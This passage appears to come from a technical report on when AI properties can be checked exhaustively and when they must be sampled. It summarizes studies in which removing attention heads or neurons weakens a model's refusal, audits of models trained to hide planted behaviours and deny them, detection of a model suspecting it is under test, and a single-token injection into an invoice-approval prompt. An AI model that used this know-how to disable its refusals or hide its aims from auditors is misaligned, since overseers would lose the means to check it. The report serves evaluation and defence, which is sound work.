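Unreachable tokens are the clearest case. The check decodes each token ID to text and encodes that text again. It is deterministic, and its result depends only on the tokenizer's files and settings, not on the model.

A model's developer can check every token for under-training by counting how often its ID occurs in the training text and choosing a cut-off, such as 100 occurrences. Outsiders usually can't see that text, so they test for a consequence of under-training instead, such as the model failing to repeat the token. They can still test every token, but their conclusions depend on the prompts they use and on what they count as a failure.

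A reward model's ranking of one-token answers easily meets the conditions for exhaustive checking, because the model outputs the scores directly and no judge has to interpret them. The check covers only the ranking for one question, not whether that ranking is good or how the model would score a paragraph.

### Does refusal depend on any one component?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would still refuse 100 harmful requests if any one attention head stopped working. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the test requires 102,400 replies. Generating that many is easily feasible, but deciding whether each one is a refusal is hard.

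Stock phrases are a poor guide to whether a model has refused. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that a model can begin with "I'm sorry" and then give a harmful answer, or refuse without using any standard phrase. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed 200 heads from a Qwen model, after which 46% of its replies took the form "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". A program that searches for apologies would count these expressions of confusion as refusals.

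*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a search through the heads of a small Qwen model that found no single head or layer necessary for refusal. Some removals seemed to stop the refusals, but the replies were gibberish. If the code for removing a head does nothing, refusal stays at 100% for every head and the model looks robust, so the researchers checked that removing a head changed the scores for the next token. Any sweep that finds nothing needs a control like this.

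Neurons make a much longer list. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ranked all 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B with a quick estimate. They ran 16 harmful prompts through the model, each in its original form and in a slightly altered one, and computed

importance of neuron n = cₙ · Δaₙ

Here Δaₙ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, and cₙ measures how strongly the neuron's output favours the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. A neuron scores close to zero if its activation doesn't change or if its output has no influence on those words. The ranking took 32 runs, whereas removing every neuron in turn on the same prompts would take 5.6 million.

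Liu and colleagues then removed the 50 highest-ranked neurons together and gave the model 520 harmful requests. The form of the reply changed for 80% of them, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three replies counted as harmful compliance, all with disclaimers. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect on the model's preference for opening with a refusal. The highest-ranked neurons therefore seem to control how this model words a refusal much more than whether it refuses.

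But in a shorter test with the same 50 neurons removed, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance. That test used only the first 60 tokens of each reply and sorted replies into two groups, whereas the larger test had separate categories for warnings and unclear replies. Many of the 12 were probably warnings. Removing the same neurons from the same model produced a compliance rate of 86% by one measure and 0.6% by the other, so a developer has to define refusal before starting a sweep.

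The ranking also depends on which requests are used to produce it. When Liu and colleagues repeated it with prompts about suicide, only 66% of the top 50 neurons were the same, and the neuron ranked first for harmful requests in general wasn't in the top 500. Removing the original 50 neurons changed the replies to 7 of the 17 suicide prompts from unclear to refusals.

Results also differ between models, so a finding about Qwen3-4B may not hold for another model. The same kind of removal had no effect on refusal in Gemma 2 9B, but *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (seven models) and *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026, eight models) report that disabling one neuron or a very small share of neuron activations can weaken refusal.

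The Qwen3-4B study doesn't strictly answer the question about single components. Although it made an estimate for every neuron, its main test removed 50 at once. Testing each neuron directly on 100 requests, with 30 tokens per request and 100 per reply, would take about four days on one chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The test would produce 35 million replies, and a judge that is wrong about one in a thousand would make about 35,000 mistakes. The developer would therefore have to recheck every neuron that seemed to matter.

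Scoring every head can also reveal components that work against refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal vector whether it would refuse. In several models that reason before answering, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They fed each head's output to the classifier separately and traced the drop to a small set of heads, mostly in later layers. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. A sweep works well here because researchers can confirm the ranking with a separate test of the model's replies.

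### Groups of components

Even a perfect sweep of single components reveals little about groups, partly because of self-repair. Components can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 16 prompts that contained false claims, and it corrected 14 of them. The model lost one correction when they removed one neuron and two when they removed another, but it lost five when they removed both, rather than the three expected from the single-neuron results. The model has about 147,000 neurons, so an exhaustive test of pairs would have to cover nearly 11 billion.

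Developers can instead train a model so that no small group matters much. Huang and colleagues found that four models relied heavily on a small share of their attention heads to refuse requests. They trained the models further on harmful requests, switching off a random half of the heads each time, so the models had to learn to refuse with whichever heads were left. Afterwards, harmful replies increased much more gradually as the researchers removed more heads, while scores on general tests hardly changed.

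This evidence is limited because Huang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests and removed heads in the order given by one importance score. A different order might do more damage. One of the four models also still gave harmful replies to 21% of the prompts in one type of attack.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, worked with directions in the model's activations instead of heads. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that refusal relied on, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. When they blocked all ten directions in the finished Llama 3 8B model, it gave harmful replies to 1% of 200 requests, up from 0%. A comparison model, trained with only the newest direction blocked each time, lost nearly all its refusals in the same test.

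That is strong evidence of redundancy, but the ten directions the search found aren't a complete list of the ways refusal could fail. The last five were barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that by then refusal had moved into mechanisms that no single direction captures.

### Honesty, concealed aims and long tasks

An honest statement is one that the speaker believes. A developer can't check the honesty of every statement a model could make, because the number of possible statements is unlimited and we have no direct way to measure what a model believes. Checking a model's answers to 1,000 factual questions measures its accuracy on those questions, not its honesty.

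Looking for "honesty neurons" doesn't solve this problem, because the same neurons can help in one situation and harm in another. When Liu and colleagues removed 20 neurons from the small Qwen model, the share of correct answers it gave up after a user objected fell from 37% to zero on a set of 30 questions. But the model also became less likely to correct a false claim in a user's first message. A sweep that used only one kind of conversation would have made these neurons look simply good or simply bad.

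Concealed aims are even harder to check, because the auditor doesn't know which situations bring them out. To measure how well auditing can find them, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

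With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many different opening passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read the model's internals helped less overall, though in one group of models sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read internals helped find it. Three of them used 50 generic prompts, which probably gave the model no reason to think it was talking to an Anthropic researcher. An auditor could examine every feature and neuron on those prompts and still miss the behaviour. Real hidden aims may be harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with short,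 narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces.

An agent's behavior on long tasks can't be checked exhaustively because each step depends on the ones before it. A task with 50 steps and only two options at each step has about 10¹⁵ possible paths, and a real agent has far more than two options. Its surroundings also change as it works. Testers can only sample, by replaying particular tasks and counting bad outcomes.

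### Reading activations in plain language

If we could read what a model represents at every token, it might seem possible to audit its thoughts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that description. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the vector, the more information about it the description must contain.

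Each token's description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. A full reading would also cover only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. In one audit, the descriptions from a reader trained on a later layer never included the concept that explained the model's behaviour.

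Researchers used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They used it to describe 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description showed such a suspicion. In one test, this flagged fewer transcripts than reading the replies, in which the model sometimes stated its suspicion. If such a statement takes up 25 tokens of a 5,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it entirely 78% of the time.

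Reading every token might not have fixed this, because even the tokens right next to the statement had descriptions that didn't mention it. More readings would also produce more false alarms. If one description in 1,000 wrongly suggests suspicion, 50 readings will flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model had no suspicion, and 5,000 readings will flag more than 99%. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and nobody can check them against the model's actual beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test whether the measure moved in the right direction, for example whether more realistic prompts lowered it. It generally did, so the measure is useful for comparing tests, but it can't show that a particular model had no suspicion.

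Another 2026 experiment tested these readouts on 84 AuditBench models, the original 56 plus 28 that weren't trained to hide their behaviour. Giving the auditing agent a description of every token wasn't feasible, so the experiment compared tokens chosen at random with tokens chosen by how well the original vector could be rebuilt from their descriptions.

In single-turn tests, random choice was slightly more robust than the other methods. The stronger kind of concealment training cut its score by 93% and the main alternative's score to zero. In longer tests designed to draw out evidence, random choice was no longer the best. Those tests also revealed behaviours that the single-turn tests missed, such as writing exploitable flaws into reward functions. The evidence is thin, with only five runs per model, and the program that judged the readouts already had the list of 14 behaviours, which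 a real auditor wouldn't have.

An auditor who uses readouts therefore samples twice, first situations and then tokens. Choosing the tokens at random, rather than by hand, lets the auditor put an upper limit on how many suspicious tokens a clean result could have missed. By the rule of three, after 50 clean readings up to 6% of the tokens could still be suspicious, or 300 tokens in a reply of 5,000, even if every reading is correct.

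A better plan is to run a tool that needs little compute, such as a simple classifier, on every token, then read the descriptions for the tokens it flags and for a random sample of the rest to see what it misses. But an auditor with a limited budget should probably spend most of it on testing more varied situations, since the most successful AuditBench tools all worked by generating varied prompts.

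### A worked protocol

A property that fails the three-condition test as a whole may still have a part that passes. In that case, it makes sense to check every item in the part that can be fully listed and sample the rest. The following example uses invented results.

A company uses Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to pay an invoice immediately or hold it for a person to check. Suppliers can type anything into the reference field. The company wants to know whether a single token in that field can change the decision from "hold" to "pay".

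**Define the measurement.** The program compares the model's scores for the two possible answers:

margin = score of "hold" − score of "pay"

The model holds the invoice if the margin is positive. The company records the model version, the number format, the full prompt and the invoice. This invoice is a borderline case that the model correctly holds.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 128,000 text tokens are unreachable or hold only part of a character. The program sweeps through the other 127,000, putting each into the field, checking that the tokenizer hasn't merged it with its neighbours, and recording the margin. With a 200-token prompt, this takes about 68 minutes on the chip assumed above. Twelve tokens give a negative margin.

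To verify the results, the program repeats the measurement in 32-bit arithmetic for those twelve tokens and for every other token with a margin below 0.5, because rounding can hide a change as well as cause one. Two of the twelve go back to "hold" and one of the others changes to "pay", which leaves eleven. The program then has the model write its full answer for each of the eleven, to confirm that it matches the scores. Finally, a person reads the list, because different causes need different repairs. A token like "approved" may have worked because of its meaning, while a leftover username points to a badly trained token.

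**Sample contexts.** The company draws 300 invoices at random from those the model held in March. The program repeats the whole sweep and the verification for each invoice, which takes about two weeks on one chip or two days on eight. Trying only the eleven known tokens would take 3,300 runs, but it would miss tokens that are harmless in the first invoice and work in another. In 18 invoices, or 6%, the program finds at least one token that changes the decision, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9%. If it had found none, the upper limit would have been 1%.

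The company can now state its claim: "On the first invoice, exactly 11 of the 127,000 tokens tested change the decision from hold to pay when entered alone in the reference field. We estimate that 6% of the invoices held in March (95% confidence interval 4% to 9%) have at least one such token. We did not test strings of two or more tokens, other fields or other months."

The "exactly 11" comes from the sweep and the 6% from the sample, and both apply only to the recorded model version, prompt and number format. If the company changes any of these, it has to run the test again.
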